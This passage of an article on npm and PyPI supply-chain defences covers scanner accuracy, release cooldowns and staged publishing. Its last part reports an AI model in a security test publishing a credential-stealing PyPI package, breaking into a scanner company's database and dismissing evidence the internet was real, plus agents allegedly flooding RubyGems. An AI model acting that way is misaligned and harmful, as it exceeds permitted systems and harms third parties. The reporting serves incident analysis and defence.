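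The paper also gives results for other thresholds. The last column is calculated from its counts.

| Limit on false-positive rate | Malicious releases caught, of 216 | False alarms | Precision | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 0.75% | 748 |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% | 253 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% | 26 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% | 4.7 |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.8% | 3.0 |

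Catching more malicious packages wouldn't raise precision much. Even if the model had caught all 216 at the 1% limit, precision would have been 22% because of its 781 false alarms.

The detection rates are probably too high. The researchers took their list of malicious releases from public databases and added the ones their own models found. A malicious release that nobody noticed would count as harmless, so the 124 misses at the 0.1% limit are a minimum.

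A company that watches only the packages it uses can tolerate a much more sensitive scanner. The researchers ran the same model for a multinational software company with a limit of 10%. It checked 1,596 releases in 37 days and raised 46 false alarms, slightly more than one a day.

A scanner's precision on npm depends on whose count of malicious packages is right. If the "hundreds" a day that GitHub reports means 300 out of 30,000, a scanner that caught them all with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 50%. OpenSourceMalware counted around 46 a day earlier in 2026, which would give the same scanner a precision of 13%.

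### Eleven npm tools on the same packages

Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious versions of npm packages and 7,288 popular harmless packages. The malicious ones came from academic collections and from mirrors that still held packages npm had removed. Three experts reviewed 7,787 candidates from these sources and judged that 1,367 of them, more than one in six, were not malicious. Earlier studies that used such collections without checking them may have trained or tested their scanners on many mislabeled packages.

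The table shows eight of the results. The false-positive rates and the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Tool | Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% of uploads were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Rules | 98.7% | 85.5% | 50% | 1% |
| Packj, dynamic mode | Running the package | 95.5% | 63.9% | 57% | 1% |
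| IntelGuard | Language model with past cases | 93.8% | 1.5% | 98% | 39% |
| OSSGadget | Rules | 91.6% | 79.3% | 50% | 1% |
| GuardDog | Rules | 89.9% | 2.5% | 97% | 27% |
| SAP, decision tree | Machine learning | 65.6% | 0.07% | 99.9% | 91% |
| GENIE | Rules | 46.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 83% |
| SocketAI | Language model | 44.4% | 0.7% | 98% | 39% |

Precision is much higher in the test than it would be on a registry because nearly half of the test packages were malicious. But the estimates in the last column may be too pessimistic, because popular packages are large and tend to set off more false alarms than ordinary ones. The figures for SAP and GENIE are also uncertain, since they rest on only five and seven false alarms, respectively.

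The tools give different results because they require different amounts of evidence to flag a package. In static mode, Packj flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions, so it flags most harmless packages too. GENIE flags a package only if it finds a particular chain of suspicious steps, and it misses more than half of the attacks. Tools that read only code files also miss the 21% of malicious versions that had no malicious JavaScript and relied entirely on install scripts.

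IntelGuard had the best balance of precision and detection rate, followed by GuardDog. IntelGuard and SocketAI use the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard caught 49 percentage points more of the malicious versions. SocketAI prompts the model to challenge its own suspicions, and the model often dropped correct ones as a result. IntelGuard gives the model similar cases from over 8,000 reports on past attacks.

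The ranking may be unreliable. Many of the malicious test packages came from public advisories, so IntelGuard's reports may describe some of the packages it was tested on. The experts who labelled the packages looked mainly at the places GuardDog and OSSGadget had flagged, which could favour those two tools. Guo and colleagues also had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so Socket's commercial scanner may do better.

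Using two tools together can help, depending on how they are combined. Flagging a package when either GuardDog or Packj raises an alarm adds 665 correct detections to GuardDog's total, but also 6,015 false alarms. Flagging a package only when both GuardDog and IntelGuard raise an alarm gives a detection rate of 86% and lowers the false-positive rate to about 0.4%. If 1% of uploads were malicious, precision would then be about 69%, compared with 39% for IntelGuard alone.

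Some tools also got worse on newer packages. The SAP decision tree caught 87% of malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that attackers had moved to shorter, plainer code that looked more harmless, not to more sophisticated disguises. GuardDog recovered because its maintainers updated its rules. The researchers found that 80% of the malicious versions used no evasion technique, and they suggest this was because npm didn't scan packages before publication. npm had started doing so by the time the paper appeared, so attackers now have more reason to try evasion.

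### What a language-model scanner costs

CHASE, the PyPI scanner that Toda and Mori built, uses several language models. One plans the investigation, while others decode hidden text or look up the web addresses they find. On a test set of 500 malicious packages and 2,500 recently published harmless ones, it caught 98.4% of the malicious packages on the first attempt. Its scans of the rest timed out, but it classified them correctly on later attempts. It wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished scanning, or 0.08%. At least one of the two set its version number in an insecure but not malicious way.

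One package in six was malicious in this test. If only 0.235% were malicious, as in the PyPI study, CHASE's precision would fall from 99.6% to about 74%. That estimate is rough because the test produced only two false alarms, too few to measure the false alarm rate well. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%, which would put precision between 44% and 96%.

The median analysis took about four and a half minutes. Toda and Mori ran ten analyses at a time on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, which works out to about 27 seconds per package. At that speed, one processor could examine about 3,200 packages a day. PyPI averaged about 4,200 releases a day in 2025, so two processors might be enough for it, and npm would need about ten.

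Toda and Mori thought commercial models would cost too much at this volume, so they used smaller ones they could run themselves. They also limited the analysis to files that run at installation or when a program first loads the package. In practice, they would have a fast scanner examine everything and use CHASE only on suspicious packages, which would cut the cost greatly. But CHASE would then not examine any malicious packages the fast scanner missed.

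### Laboratory scores and live uploads

Scanners usually do worse on live uploads than on prepared datasets. The best model in *One Detector Fits All* caught 95% of malicious packages in the laboratory at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 69% of those uploaded to PyPI in late 2024. Training on those uploads raised its detection rate on the next batch from 71% to 83%. The paper also reports that the precision of Cerebro, another machine-learning scanner, fell from about 95% in the laboratory to about 18% on live uploads.

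A scanner's measured accuracy also depends on the dataset. GuardDog wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the harmless npm packages in the comparison by Guo and colleagues, but 8.2% of the harmless PyPI packages in the CHASE test. In a third test, on an older PyPI dataset, it caught only 6.6% of malicious packages when the researchers held its false-positive rate to 1%. GuardDog's rules differ between the two registries and change over time, so no single figure describes its accuracy.

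One reason for the gap is that real uploads include odd packages that datasets rarely contain. The scanner in *MalGuard* had a precision of 78% on live PyPI uploads. Of its 31 false alarms, 25 were test demos and six were pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" messages. The scanner's detection rate on these uploads is unknown because nobody examined the tens of thousands of packages it didn't flag.

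### Why registries hesitate to block automatically

PyPI introduced automatic malware checks in 2020 and switched them off two years later. To find out why, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people who had built or run the checks and an academic who studies malicious packages. Their study, *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, came out in 2023 as *Bad Snakes*. Three interviews is a small sample, but fewer than ten people worked on PyPI's malware scanning at the time.

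PyPI's administrators considered even a false-positive rate of 0.01% too high. PyPI received about 20,000 releases a week at the time, so that rate would mean about two false alarms a week, which would take little work to review. Such a strict limit makes more sense for a system that blocks packages automatically, because every false alarm would stop a legitimate release.

An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, and each report took about a minute to assess. PyPI was already removing about 20 malicious packages a week, which took up all of that time. *One Detector Fits All* argues that its model fits within the 20 minutes because its false alarms would take only 15 minutes a week. But someone would also have to read the correct alarms, which brings the total to about 33 minutes.

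The people from PyPI also doubted that scanning was the best use of their time, because most malicious packages had almost no real downloads and a skilled attacker could always get around a check. They mainly wanted to get rid of frequent, low-effort attacks.

Scanners at the time made many errors. Chainguard reports that three of its researchers tested PyPI's checks and two other scanners on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. False-positive rates ranged from 15% to 97%, and one harmless package set off 145,799 alerts. Dark Reading's *One-Third of Popular PyPI Packages Mistakenly Flagged as Malicious* reports that PyPI's checks caught 59% of the malicious packages. Requiring more alerts before flagging a package made the tools miss most of the malicious ones.

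GitHub paused Dependabot's malware alerts from 2022 until March 2026 because private packages often had the same names as malicious public ones. In *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026), GitHub warns that name clashes can still cause false alarms.

Scanners have improved a great deal since the interviews. The model in *One Detector Fits All* had a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, but that is still nine times the rate that PyPI's administrators rejected. PyPI's quarantine has also made mistakes easier to undo, though automatic quarantine still depends on reports from trusted outsiders.

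npm has gone further by blocking packages before publication, although GitHub had warned in April 2026 that a false-positive rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. A mistake before publication delays one publisher, whereas wrongly removing a package that people already use can break their projects too, as npm's removal of floatdrop's packages did in 2018.

GitHub also introduced a rule for legitimate packages that look like malware, such as tools for testing a company's defences. Publishers must declare these packages in their settings, include a text file explaining their purpose and publish with two-factor authentication. Later versions can't drop the declaration, and it doesn't guarantee approval. OpenSourceMalware takes the rule as a sign that GitHub expects its scanner to block legitimate packages. That seems right, since GitHub has been emailing maintainers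 who need to add the declaration to avoid being blocked by default. The rule can reduce false alarms if honest publishers follow it, though OpenSourceMalware objects that no attacker will declare a package.

### A known worm gets through

On 7 September 2026, six weeks after npm announced its new scanning, malicious versions of four packages appeared on the registry. Aikido found that they contained the same Shai-Hulud file used in the May attack on the @antv packages, when a hijacked account published 639 malicious versions in an hour. The files' hashes matched (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*).

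The security company Corgea (2026) found in npm's records that all four versions have publication times within about a second of 09:25 UTC, and that npm replaced them with security placeholders at 13:50. The packages were therefore available for up to four hours and 25 minutes, longer than the hijacked axios release in March. That time may have been a few minutes shorter if the records show when the publisher uploaded the packages, not when the scan released them.

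Checking a file's hash against a list of known malicious files takes almost no time and hardly ever flags a harmless package. OpenSourceMalware, though sceptical of the new scanning, had predicted that it would catch anything that reused Shai-Hulud code unchanged.

Corgea concludes that if an exact copy got through, slightly altered versions could too, but that depends on why the copy got through. A check may not have run, or the file may have been missing from a list, and neither fault would reveal much about how well the scanner recognises new code.

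One missed package is weak evidence about a scanner's overall detection rate, because the packages it blocks never become public. If npm receives 300 malicious packages a day and the scanner stops 99% of them, three will still get through every day.

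## Holding new releases back until they have been checked

Even a fast scanner leaves a few minutes in which automated tools can install a malicious release. GitHub's Dependabot warns about malware, but it also proposes updates to a project's dependencies. When attackers hijacked the axios package on 31 March 2026, Dependabot moved a public repository to a malicious version within five minutes of its upload, according to *Supply chain attacks every other morning* by the security company GitGuardian. The company saw at least 895 public repositories upgrade to a malicious version. A cooldown makes an installer or update tool ignore versions younger than a set age, which gives scanners and maintainers days to find a problem before users install the new version.

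### What a cooldown blocks

Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) gives the example of a project that accepts any version of LiteLLM from 1.80 up to, but not including, 2.0. One safe version is three weeks old, and an attacker published a malicious one yesterday. The installer would normally take yesterday's version, but with a one-week cooldown it takes the older one.

The protection depends on the length of the cooldown, *c*, and the exposure window, *w*. If the registry removes a malicious version within *c*, the installer never accepts it. Otherwise, users can still install it during the remaining *w* − *c*. A three-day cooldown therefore leaves users exposed for two days of a five-day attack. The latest version of function-flag had been on npm for 14 months, so a seven-day cooldown would have cut the time in which people could install it by less than 2%.

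A cooldown only matters when the installer is choosing a version. If a lockfile already names a malicious release, the installer fetches it whatever its age, as AWS explains in *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux*. A company can close this gap by applying the rule on a server between its staff and the public registries. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a server that holds back new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. The server refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones Jurković looked at were ordinary releases of well-known tools. Any cooldown will mostly delay harmless releases, because nearly all releases are harmless.

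### How many attacks a wait would have avoided

The security company JFrog recommended holding new releases back for two weeks in 2023. Its *N-Day Hijack* (2023) examined five incidents from late 2021 to the end of 2022. Detection took hours for the hijacks of ua-parser-js and coa, two days for the sabotage of colors and faker by their own author, and five days for an attack on users of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It took eight days for node-ipc, whose maintainer added code that destroyed files on Russian and Belarusian computers. A 14-day wait would therefore have avoided all five incidents.

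Five incidents is a small sample, and JFrog sells a product that can enforce a 14-day wait. JFrog also measured time to detection, but a cooldown has to last until the malicious package is removed. The difference may matter for node-ipc, because a later survey of 21 incidents, *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, lists that package's exposure window as "Weeks+". If that is right, even 14 days might not have been enough.

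The table compares this study with later ones. Andrew Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports the count by the programmer William Woodruff.

| Analysis | Cases | Wait | Cases avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | 5 incidents, 2021–2022 | 14 days | 5 |
| Woodruff | 10 attacks | 7 days | 8 |
| *Minimum Release Age* | 21 incidents, 2018–2026 | 7 days | 11, and 2 more shortened |
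| Santos-Grueiro | 41 hijacked releases, 2018–2026 | 1 day | 36 |
| AWS | 5 attacks, August 2025 to May 2026 | 1 day | 5 |

Cooldowns have the lowest success rate in the survey of 21 incidents, partly because it includes attacks that no package cooldown could address, such as the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers tampered with a company's own build process. Five of the incidents were either attacks of this kind or accidental flaws such as Log4Shell. A seven-day wait would have avoided 11 of the other 16.

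However, at least two of those 11 attacks might have succeeded despite a cooldown. In the attack on Ledger Connect Kit, a library for cryptocurrency wallets, websites fetched the newest version directly each time they ran, so a cooldown in a developer's installer would have made no difference. In the Trivy attack, according to StepSecurity, the attacker redirected 76 of the 77 existing version labels of a build tool to malicious code. A rule based on a version's age may not catch a later change to that version.

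The five attacks AWS cites are a selective sample. StepSecurity counted 56 attacks on trusted components in the year to August 2026, although some were outside npm and PyPI. AWS also says the TanStack attack had an exposure window of 30 minutes, but a developer installed one of the malicious packages 77 minutes after publication. A one-day wait would still have blocked that install.

Santos-Grueiro's figures are the most useful for deciding how long to wait, because they cover the most releases and include removal times. If a one-day wait keeps out 36 of the 41 releases, a week can keep out at most five more. The longer wait protects against slower cases such as PyTorch, but users get every harmless update six days later. All of this evidence concerns hijacked releases of known packages. Newly created malicious packages can stay up much longer, and nobody seems to have measured how many of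 them a cooldown would stop.

### Which tools now wait

Cooldowns began as a way to avoid broken updates. Renovate, another update bot, introduced one in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a version within 72 hours of releasing it, which could break projects that had already updated to that version. After the attacks of 2025, most JavaScript and Python installers added a cooldown for security reasons.

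| Tool | Purpose | Cooldown available since | Default wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Proposes updates in many languages | July 2025 | Three days, since July 2026 |
| pnpm | Installs JavaScript packages | September 2025 | One day, since April 2026 |
| uv | Installs Python packages | December 2025 | None |
| pip | Installs Python packages | April 2026 | None |
| npm | Installs JavaScript packages | February 2026 | None |

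The dates for uv and pip are for relative rules such as "nothing newer than seven days". Both tools could already exclude releases published after a fixed date, but someone had to keep moving that date forward.

GitHub announced Dependabot's new default on 14 July 2026 in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*. Its later post, *The case for a cooldown*, justifies the three-day wait by citing a review of 21 incidents, apparently the same survey. But that survey tested a seven-day wait, and the PyTorch attack, which lasted five days, would have got past a three-day one.

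Before the change, few projects had turned the feature on. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135, about 9%, had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Most of the adopters who gave a reason cited security. Nearly two thirds of the general waits that projects set were seven days. Warnings from security checking tools prompted many of the adoptions, and one of these tools, zizmor, flags any wait under seven days by default. If maintainers of popular projects mostly act after a tool's warning, defaults probably matter more than optional settings.

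The security company Snyk's update bot holds back automatic upgrades for 21 days, while the code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours. VS Code doesn't delay extensions from publishers it trusts, including Microsoft. Attackers hijacked Microsoft packages on PyPI in May and November 2026. Since October, GitHub has also offered companies a firewall that can block brand-new npm versions (Zorz, 2026, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*).

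Cooldowns steer people towards older releases, so those releases have to stay as their maintainers left them. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, which stops anyone with a stolen credential from adding malicious files to them. PyPI says the limit also spares administrators the confusion of releases in which only some files are malicious. An attacker can still add a file to a release that is between 7 and 14 days old and has already passed a seven-day cooldown, but pip and uv can exclude that file because PyPI lists an upload time for each one.

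### The Nx case

A cooldown also fails if the installer doesn't support it. On 11 May 2026, a contributor to Nx, a set of tools for managing large code projects, ran pnpm in a repository that belonged to another organisation. The repository's settings included a seven-day cooldown, but they also set the pnpm version to 10.14, and pnpm didn't support cooldowns until 10.16. The older version ignored the cooldown without a warning and installed a malicious TanStack package that was 77 minutes old.

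The package stole the contributor's GitHub credentials and was using them within 74 seconds of being run. Hsu (2026), in *Postmortem*, confirms that the theft led to the malicious release of the Nx Console extension a week later. Previously, only press reports had linked the two. The release reached Microsoft's extension marketplace on 18 May. A maintainer who wasn't expecting a release noticed the automatic notification email and removed it from the marketplace after about 17 minutes. The release stayed on Open VSX, which sends no such email, for about 36 minutes.

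Microsoft counted 28 installs, but Nx recorded about 6,000 activations of the malicious version. One installation can produce several activations, so the number of victims is uncertain. VS Code's two-hour delay is longer than either exposure window, so it would have protected people who relied on automatic updates if their version of the editor had the delay.

Hsu recommends pinning a version of pnpm that supports cooldowns and making the build fail if an older one is in use. Older versions of pip also silently ignore the cooldown setting, which is why AWS describes it as safe to deploy immediately. This keeps builds from breaking, but a company could wrongly believe that all its machines are holding back new releases. Semgrep avoids this problem by requiring a recent enough version of uv in each project.

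### Arguments against waiting

A cooldown delays security fixes along with other releases, so known flaws stay unpatched longer. Most tools therefore allow exceptions. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately, and switches off a project's own pnpm or Yarn cooldown when it does. Users of npm and pip can override the wait for a single command.

AWS's example script for npm turns off the cooldown and installs the latest version of each flawed package, which could be a hijacked release published after the fix. Its script for pip avoids this risk by requesting the fixed version by number.

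Dependabot's exception also requires a published advisory about the flaw. Without one, the fix waits like any other update. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt releases that fixed security flaws. Projects with evidence of using Dependabot's security updates took a median of 73.2 days, while those that had it propose ordinary version updates took 10.4 days. A three-day cooldown would add little to the slower group's median but almost a third to that of the faster group, which seems to get its fixes through the ordinary updates that a cooldown delays.

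Another objection is that cooldowns only work because other people don't use them. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait rely on others to install new releases and get hacked before the registry removes the malicious version. If everyone waited, there would be no victims to raise the alarm.

The usual reply is that scanners check new releases without waiting out the cooldown. Endor Labs says it detected both malicious versions of agent-framework within three minutes, and outside scanners had detected the axios attack before the project's collaborator contacted npm. The Nx Console attack came to light through an email. None of these discoveries required a victim. LiteLLM is the best counterexample, because the first reports came from users. With fewer early users, that attack might have lasted longer than two and a half hours, but every scanner would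 have had to miss it for a week for it to reach someone with a seven-day cooldown.

The accusation that people who wait are free-riding is only partly fair, because waiting can also protect others. A worm can't spread through a machine that never installs it. In the earlier worm example, each poisoned package led to two more an hour. If half of the installs came from machines with a cooldown, that would fall to one an hour, and the worm would grow only if the exposure window were longer than an hour, instead of 30 minutes.

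A harder objection to answer is that malicious code can stay inactive until the wait is over. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that this makes age a weak substitute for evidence that a package is safe. Sonatype sells an alternative, but GitHub also says its own default waiting period does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems. In 2018, attackers added a malicious dependency to event-stream, a popular npm package, and it went unnoticed for about two months.

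An attacker who waits out a cooldown risks being stopped, because scanners can read the public code and the owner of a stolen account may recover it in the meantime. But nearly all the attacks in the table took place when few users had a cooldown, so the attackers had little reason to wait. The share of attacks that a one-day cooldown stops will probably fall as cooldowns become common and attackers adjust.

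### Making the registry wait

A registry could impose the wait itself, so projects that never change their settings would benefit too. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes doing this with an upload queue. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already separates uploading from general distribution. A new package first enters a branch called "unstable" and usually moves to "testing" after two to ten days, depending on its urgency and the available tests. The community server gem.coop offers an experimental address for Ruby packages that holds new releases back for 48 hours.

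A hold adds little scanning work. With a one-day hold, a day's releases would always be waiting, but scanners would check the same number as they do now. The difficulty is deciding which urgent fixes may skip the queue, and PyPI's small staff has little time to spare. In *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (2026), Nesbitt suggests paying for a shared review service so that each project doesn't have to work out its own exceptions.

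A registry would also have to let outside scanners read the versions it was holding. Otherwise a long hold would delay detection by the companies that find many of the malicious packages, because they could not start scanning until it ended. npm's scan before publication leaves most of the detection to GitHub, but it usually takes only a few minutes.

Since 22 May 2026, npm has also offered staged publishing, which had been under discussion since 2020, according to The Register's *NPM registry sets stage for more secure package publishing*. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that a project's build pipeline uploads the finished archive to a queue, where nobody can install it. A maintainer can inspect the archive and approve it with two-factor authentication, or reject it. A project can limit its pipeline to staging, so that npm rejects its attempts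 to publish directly.

In ChainDrop, attackers published malicious versions of keyv and related packages through the maintainer's own pipelines. Enforced staging would have held those versions until the maintainer approved them. Staging doesn't help if the attacker can also pass the two-factor check, or if a busy maintainer approves a release without looking at it. It is also optional and applies only to packages that already exist, according to InfoQ (2026). Extending it to new packages would do little to stop malicious ones, since the attacker would be the maintainer and would approve the release.

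PyPI has no equivalent yet. A Python Enhancement Proposal, PEP 694, would define a new upload protocol with "staged previews", which let maintainers test a release before making it public. The protocol could also let PyPI notify publishers that a release is on hold. That would remove one obstacle to checking packages before publication, though not the problem of false alarms. PEP 694 would also define what it means for a release to be closed to new files. Until then, PyPI advises people not to rely on its 14-day rule, because installers cannot check whether a release is closed.

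## AI agents that have published malicious code

In nearly all the attacks described so far, people chose the target and published the package. In 2026, AI agents published malicious code, certainly in one case and probably in another. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as running commands and browsing the web, without a person approving each one.

Some attackers use AI only to write the code, then publish it themselves. A package made this way may look unfamiliar to a scanner, but a person still has to open an account, upload the package and use whatever it steals, all of which an agent can do itself.

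### Malicious code written with AI

Some recent evidence of AI-written malicious packages comes from Amazon. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company blames a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open source software. Amazon says that generative AI is "already changing what malicious software packages look like" and that it helps the group hide malware in software that developers trust.

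Language models could make scanners that look for code resembling earlier attacks less effective. Many attackers now upload near-copies of one package, but an attacker could easily have a language model write each copy differently. Scanners that check behaviour should be less affected, because malicious code still has to collect something and send it somewhere.

Signs of AI authorship don't help much in finding malicious packages, because many harmless packages now contain AI-written code. These signs also don't show who published a package. Amazon's findings are therefore evidence that attackers use AI to prepare packages, but only weak evidence that AI agents publish them.

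### How mlflow-ui reached PyPI

The clearest case of an agent publishing a malicious package is mlflow-ui, which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI on 18 July 2026 while its developer, Anthropic, was testing its ability to attack computer systems. The model was instructed to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and was told that the environment was a simulation without internet access.

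In fact the connection was open, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. The model also ran without the filters Anthropic applies to its released models, because the test was meant to measure what the model could do.

The model found that the fictional company's setup instructions told new developers to install a Python package nobody had registered. It planned to register the name and wait for the company's machines to install its code. After a long search for an email address that PyPI would accept, it opened an account and published a package that stole credentials.

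The journalist Hakan describes mlflow-ui as an imitation of the popular package mlflow. But the model took the name from the setup instructions, so whoever wrote the exercise probably chose to make the names similar.

Anthropic's fuller assessment in September numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881. The model had decided to upload a package by action 69 but didn't publish one until about action 1,395. It spent most of the actions in between trying to get a PyPI account, and the sign-up checks seem to have slowed it far more than any work on the code.

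Anthropic didn't name the package in its July report. A member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents, who goes by Boyd, identified it. Hakan checked the answer against public download data and PyPI's change log.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 UTC | The model creates the mlflow-ui project on PyPI |
| 18 July, by about 11:45 | PyPI quarantines the project |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its test transcripts |
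| 24 July | Anthropic finds the incident |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account |
| 6 September | Boyd tells the group that mlflow-ui is probably the package |

Anthropic started the review because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to learn that its model had attacked anyone.

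### How quickly PyPI blocked it

In its July account, Anthropic says that the package was available for roughly an hour and that PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. According to Hakan, PyPI's log shows that the registry quarantined the project within 18 minutes of its creation.

The log is better evidence because PyPI records these events as they happen. Anthropic's September wording, that PyPI removed the package "within an hour", is consistent with the log. The longer figure may have been rounded up out of caution, or some scanners may have downloaded the package before the quarantine and run it afterwards. Either way, the package was probably available for no more than 18 minutes.

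The model published three versions of the package. Since a quarantine stops the owner from changing a project, all three probably appeared within those 18 minutes.

PyPI blocked mlflow-ui sooner than it blocked the first malicious version of agent-framework, even though a new package has no regular users to report it. This shows that PyPI can block a new malicious package within minutes, but one case can't show how often it does. The AWS credential stealer, also a new package, stayed up for years.

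### Who caught it

Anthropic credits PyPI's security systems with finding the malware, but *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, reports that a cybersecurity expert in Vienna discovered and warned about it.

The two accounts are compatible because reports from trusted outsiders can trigger PyPI's automatic quarantine. If the expert sent such a report, the removal would have looked automatic to Anthropic.

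Neither of the main records can confirm the expert's role in the quarantine. The log entries that Hakan describes include the time of the quarantine but not the source of the report that caused it. The 1,022-page transcript of the run that Anthropic published contains only what the model did and what came back to it, so it can't show who contacted PyPI. The expert's role is likely, but the time of the report would be needed to establish it.

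### Who installed it

Anthropic counted 15 real systems that ran the package, fewer than the 19 pip downloads in PyPI's data. Some systems may have installed more than one of the three versions.

In September, Anthropic added that it believed all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages on isolated machines to see what they do. If that is right, the package reached no ordinary developers. The first downloads of other new packages also come mostly from scanners and mirrors.

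Hakan calculates that if one percent of the real mlflow's 778,243 downloads that day had gone to the imitation, about 7,800 sets of credentials would have been at risk. However, that assumes a full day on PyPI. In 18 minutes, mlflow gets about 9,700 downloads, and one percent of those is 97. Even 97 seems high, since nothing suggests that real developers were trying to install mlflow-ui, and most of the unregistered names in Eriksen's experiment attracted comparatively few downloads.

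Heute's headline, which says the Viennese expert prevented a "digital inferno", greatly overstates the likely damage from this package, although the one known victim suffered a serious break-in.

### The scanner that became a victim

One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner. When the scanner installed mlflow-ui, the malicious code sent working credentials from the machine to a collection point the model had set up. The model then used them to get into the company's live database.

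In July, Anthropic suggested that the scanner had treated PyPI packages as safe to install. Its September explanation makes more sense: the companies were deliberately running unknown packages in isolation. The victim's mistake was therefore leaving usable credentials where the code could reach them.

*Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) explains how to avoid this. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which also scans packages. Anthropic confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not the company involved. StepSecurity runs each package on a fresh machine that holds no useful credentials, then destroys the machine. It also records every connection the package tries to make, which provides evidence if the package tries to steal something.

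Sharma also recommends screening new packages before they reach a company's builds, a service that StepSecurity sells. In the post, published the day after Anthropic's first account, Sharma says that the 15 systems installed the package because they trusted anything on PyPI. Screening may be sound advice, but if all 15 systems were scanners, the case doesn't support it, because scanners have to install new packages without waiting.

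The break-in complicates the argument for cooldowns, which depends on scanners being able to examine new releases safely while everyone else waits. The victim was one of the companies that people rely on for early warning.

The company also seems to have noticed the attack later than PyPI did. PyPI blocked the package within 18 minutes. Anthropic notified the affected organisations nine days after the upload, and says they hadn't detected the activity before then. PyPI's quarantine did not cancel the stolen credentials.

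The model prepared another malicious package after the quarantine, and the attack ended only because the session ran out of time.

### Why the model did it

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it said the model had mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. In September, it concluded that Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real and had pursued its task recklessly, but found no sign that the model had tried to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed. It abandoned its original way of uploading the package only when a message stated outright that the internet was real.

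Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring tools would have detected the incident. Its live blocking tools would have, but one tool that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because the reasoning led the tool to treat the environment as simulated. Registries and outside scanners don't have this weakness because they examine the package itself, without access to the publisher's reasons.

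Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its testing and training for such incidents. It found the four break-ins it has disclosed and no others of similar severity. Only one of the four, mlflow-ui, involved publishing a package. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed one of the four. Neither search covered customers' use of Claude or other companies' models.

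Anthropic built a simulated test with a similar fault, in which the model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply outside the simulation, but they suggest that the mlflow-ui incident reflects a common tendency. Most other tests probably didn't lead to similar incidents because they had no open internet connection.

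### The flood of packages on RubyGems

Two months before mlflow-ui, a far larger wave of uploads hit RubyGems, and the registry stopped accepting new accounts on 12 May 2026. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that bot accounts had published more than 500 junk packages, some carrying exploits, and that the target appeared to be RubyGems itself rather than its users.

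Security companies could see what the packages did but could not determine their purpose. Many contained pages from the websites of three London councils, much of which was already public. Socket suggested several explanations, including spam, an experimental worm and a program using the registry as free storage.

In September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) argued in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI's AI agents had uploaded packages to RubyGems while looking up information on the web. By their count, the agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. The agents also got a website that builds documentation for Ruby packages to run their code, and tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a flaw in the registry's server. The registry fixed the flaw more than two months later. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the agents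 obtained any keys.

The attribution is based on several clues. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as the author. An AI-text detector rated the packages it checked as entirely AI-generated. The uploads also resembled earlier edits to public wikis by agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own.

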